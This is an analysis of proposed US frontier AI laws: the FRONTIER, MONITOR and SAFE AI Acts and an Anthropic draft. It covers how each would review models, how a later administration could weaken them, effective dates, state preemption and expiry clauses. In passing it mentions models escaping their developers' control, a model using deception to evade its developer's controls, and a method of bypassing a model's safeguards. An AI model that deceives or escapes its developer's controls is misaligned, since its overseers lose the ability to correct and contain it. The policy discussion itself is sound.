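The oldest proposal began as a draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in early June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, according to LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

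The draft was mainly about disclosure and audits. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, issue a safety report before releasing each new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI. Organisations licensed by CAISI would audit the developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as Biden's 2023 order. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it placed larger developers in higher tiers based on their AI development spending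 over the previous 36 months.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The bill would have independent verification organisations evaluate the models and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

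The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

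The draft goes further than the other two in trying to control the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies told the Senate that a federal law should, at minimum, include binding standards set by the government, require independent evaluations and preserve states' right to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first of these requirements, while the SAFE AI draft appears to meet all three.

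### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

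Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

The numbers are close to those in the July FRONTIER Act, which defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (full definition in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But the Act's definition covers any "foreseeable and material" risk, while Anthropic's draft would let the government act only when the harm was imminent, which officials often cannot show before a model is in use.

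Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The events of June support the second point. The Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos off the market without having to show publicly that anyone was at risk. Under Anthropic's test, it would have needed to argue that a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards made a billion-dollar cyberattack imminent, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. This comparison assumes that the new law would displace the department's export control powers. Whether it would depends on the final wording.

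Other bills would give the power to different officials. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026). Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett, 2026).

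In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

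Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### How a hostile administration could weaken each proposal

A later president who disliked model review would probably try to weaken it before asking Congress to repeal it. The easiest way to do that would differ from bill to bill.

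| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Power over release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval | The model stays off the market |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | The model can go on sale |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Depends on the final wording |
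| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | The government can block models only for imminent, very large harm | The model can go on sale |

The MONITOR Act is the hardest to defeat by neglect. If the approval office lost its staff, developers could not release anything, and they would quickly lobby for more staff. A hostile administration would instead have to approve models without looking closely at them. That would at least leave a record of who approved each model, and officials might not want to be held responsible for one that later caused a disaster.

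The SAFE AI draft depends most on government staff. Its evaluators would be less beholden to developers than private auditors would be, but a president could leave their posts empty. If the final law let a company release its model when no evaluator was available, empty posts would end the review. The law could prevent this by barring release until an evaluation was complete, but officials could then delay releases by a company they disliked.

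Private verifiers offer some protection against staff cuts because their businesses would depend on the mandate, which gives them a reason to defend it in Congress. But a new administration could license lenient verifiers, and developers would then have little reason to choose a strict one, especially if they were paying for the verification.

All three bills give the decision to a department whose head the president can dismiss, and the secretary in Sanders's proposed department would be no more independent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an independent commission would probably offer little more protection. Congress could still require written reasons for every decision to block or approve a model, and let courts review those decisions. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", which mainly protects developers from a president who wants to block too much.

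It is harder to protect the public from a president who blocks too little, because hardly anyone would be both willing and able to sue over a missing evaluation. A duty to publish each evaluation might help, since courts have sometimes accepted that people suffer harm when the government withholds information a law entitles them to.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text lets injured people sue directly, they could keep doing so even under a president who opposed review. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep testing after the government stopped asking for results. However, damages paid after an accident could not replace review for the largest risks. The civil penalties are less durable because officials have to decide to impose them.

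Funding is also a weak point. The June draft would have given CAISI funding and a basis in statute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That would protect the centre from abolition by executive order, but later Congresses could still cut its funding. Developer fees, like those that pay for most drug review, would help only if the law also stopped Congress from using them to justify withdrawing public money.

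The bills also differ in how much they leave to later rules. The SAFE AI Act would depend heavily on standards that officials have yet to write, and a new administration could replace those with easier ones. The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards that a new administration could weaken, so there is also less in it worth preserving.

### A law that starts 19 days before an inauguration

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress passed it quickly and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, those provisions would take effect on 1 January 2029.

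| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The president signs the law, and the commerce secretary gets emergency powers almost at once |
| Mid-August 2028 | The Congressional Review Act's lookback window opens, if it follows the recent pattern |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election |
| 1 January 2029 | Most of the law's duties begin |
| 3 January 2029 | A new Congress meets |
| 20 January 2029 | A new president takes office |

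The duties would apply for 19 days under the president who signed them. A developer could release one model in December and the next in February without submitting either release to the outgoing administration. It would still need an evaluation before using a new model internally, but it could postpone that too.

The supporting rules would also be exposed unless the Commerce Department finished them within about 13 and a half months, before the lookback window opened. After Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, the department took more than ten months to propose a rule for collecting information from developers. Safety standards for models would be much harder to write. Even if proposing them took no longer, the department would have about three months left to collect comments, answer them and issue the final version.

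If the department missed the date and issued the standards in November 2028, the new Congress and president could cancel them. The statute would still require the department to set standards, but the department could not reissue substantially the same ones under the 2027 law, because that law would predate the cancellation. A developer could then argue that its model had no standard to meet.

Developers would have reason to wait for the election result before preparing to comply. They would learn it about eight weeks before the main duties began, and anything already spent solely to meet the new standards might be wasted. Chemical companies had the same incentive to wait when the EPA gave them three years to prepare for outside audits. The emergency power weakens that incentive for AI developers, because the secretary could use it at any time.

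The result might not favour deregulation. A poll commissioned by Transformer, the publication for which Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. A new administration might therefore tighten the standards, and a developer that had built only the minimum would then have to expand its testing. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to build flexible testing teams and put off buying equipment that serves only one set of rules.

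A shorter delay would help the law more than stronger wording would. If the duties began after six months, on 1 January 2028, they would be in force for more than a year before the inauguration. Evaluators could examine several new models in that time, and the next Congress would have results to judge. But haste has drawbacks, as it did for the railroads that settled for a simpler form of positive train control. Congress could reduce them by starting with a duty to submit models and existing test results, and adding the federal standards later.

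### Divided government after the midterms

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump, a Republican, will be in office for another two years. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority can schedule hearings and votes, but most laws will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, which would require many Republican votes.

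Trump's position is uncertain. His administration has already held back models from two developers, but in September he said that AI companies should police themselves. A review law would give his officials clearer powers but limit how they could use them, and he may see little advantage in such a law when he can already get results informally.

Democrats have a related problem, because Trump's commerce secretary would be the first to use the new powers. His department applied export controls to Anthropic in June without publishing its reasons. Some Democrats might prefer to wait for a president they trust, but Trahan argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to provide the safeguards voters want. Both sides might agree on a law that requires published criteria, because it would limit this administration as well as the next.

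The party is also divided over how far to go. Schiff wants licensing, while Trahan's revised bill has no binding standards. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants to ban the most advanced systems.

Republicans disagree most sharply over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Obernolte worked for months on a deal that would preempt state AI laws, but Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican representative, argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

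If a law passes in 2027 or 2028, divided government could help it last. The law would need Democratic majorities and a Republican president's signature, unless Congress overrode a veto, so both parties would share responsibility for it. With supporters in both parties, a model review office would be less exposed to the changes of party control that Lewis linked to agency terminations. But a rollback can also win support from both parties, as the 2018 bank law that weakened stress tests did.

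One Republican sponsor is still far from a coalition. If Congress passes nothing, the country will enter the 2028 election with an executive order, a signed accord and informal habits, all of which the next president could drop without consulting Congress.

### State and European law as floors

State laws would limit how far a federal reversal could go. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The best known are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws would still require developers to publish some safety information after a federal repeal, but they would not require approval before a model's release.

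California still has to decide how its law will work in practice. Its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*. A federal reversal will do less damage if the state checks what developers report and punishes false statements. If it only collects documents, developers could keep publishing frameworks while cutting the testing behind them.

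Congress can still override state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, such as those on deepfakes and chatbot disclosure, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, another LessWrong post.

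That trade would have changed the minimum requirements as well as who enforced them. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the state laws apply some duties without a revenue test. Its definition of a safety incident also left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include. But the definition did not require actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so developers would have had to report some near misses that the state laws leave out.

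Preempting state law is risky when federal policy is unstable. If the June draft had become law on 1 July 2027, its limits on the states would have lasted until 1 July 2030. A president who took office in January 2029 could have stopped enforcing the federal duties while the states still could not replace them. For more than 17 months, developers might have faced no effective rules on how they built their models.

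Congress could avoid this by restoring states' powers if the federal government missed a set number of evaluations or stopped publishing them. None of the three main bills needs such a clause, because none overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may not last, since the September Senate draft and Anthropic's draft both included some preemption of state laws, and developers have an interest in a single set of rules.

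European law gives developers another reason to keep testing. No US president can repeal the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that American companies have signed its code of practice. A developer that wants European customers must prepare much of the same safety information whatever US law requires. That could reduce the effect of a US repeal, as demand from the wider region seems to have done in Fabrizio's study of electricity.

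But Europe may change its rules too, and a developer could release a model in the United States before doing the work those rules require. If a federal reversal ended the American tests that rely on classified information about weapons, neither European nor California officials could replace them.

### The argument for rules that are easy to change

Making review permanent would be a mistake if the review itself were poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework all depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop. Congress could write today's immature tests into law or require tests that nobody knows how to run.

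Fixed thresholds also become outdated. The July FRONTIER Act reused a computing threshold that was almost three years old. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover more models, including some well behind the frontier, much as the dollar thresholds for stress tests now cover more banks. It could also miss a dangerous model whose developers found a way to train it with less computing power.

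Dangers also change. The June order was a response to hacking, and a statute that Congress passed out of the same concern might not have covered biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

A strict law can also do harm that is hard to see, because people who would have benefited from a delayed model will not know what they missed. Controls meant to improve security left defenders of computer networks without Anthropic's best model for part of June. A power to limit the pace of AI research could delay far more if officials misjudged the risk, and licensing could keep smaller companies out of the market.

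Permanent rules could be too weak as well as too strict. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would prevent stronger regulation later, because Congress might consider the subject settled. Supporters of strong review should therefore want a weak law to be easy to replace.

These are good reasons to keep the technical parts of a law flexible, but weaker reasons to make the whole duty easy to remove. Congress could put the basic obligations in the statute, requiring developers to submit their models, wait a set time and disclose the results. It could also name the dangers that evaluations must cover and leave the tests and thresholds to the regulator. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act seem to want something similar, since they describe their bill as "built to adapt".

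Flexibility would still let a hostile regulator weaken testing. Regulators cut back positive train control where Congress had left them the details, and an AI regulator could satisfy a duty to test for biological weapons with a trivial quiz. Congress could require the regulator to publish evidence that each new test was at least as good as the one it replaced, with exceptions for methods that must stay secret. That would also slow improvements, but much less than requiring Congress to approve each one.

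### Expiry dates and scheduled renewal

An expiry date is another way to correct mistakes, and its effect depends on what expires. The June draft put its time limit on the override of state laws, so states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. In the anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants, the federal duties expired. For medicines, only the FDA's power to charge fees has an expiry date.

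The drug law is the better model for AI. Congress could let the regulator's fees and its list of required tests expire every few years while the duty to submit models continued. Developers would then want a renewal as much as the regulator did, provided they could not release a model without the regulator's decision. The old tests should stay in force until the regulator adopts new ones, because otherwise a delay would benefit anyone who wanted no tests.

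A full expiry date is better suited to powers that might do serious harm if officials misused them. The clearest example is the SAFE AI draft's power to limit the pace of AI development. Nobody has used such a power before, so Congress would have good reason to review the results before extending it.

The expiry date matters as much as the scope. A five-year term starting on 1 July 2027 would end on 1 July 2032, in the middle of a presidential campaign. If the main duties began 18 months into that term, Congress would have only three and a half years of evidence. A six-year term would end in July 2033, less than six months after an inauguration, when a new majority might be eager to let the previous government's law lapse. A seven-year term would end in the summer of 2034, about 18 months after that inauguration, and regulators would have five and a half years of evaluations to show Congress.
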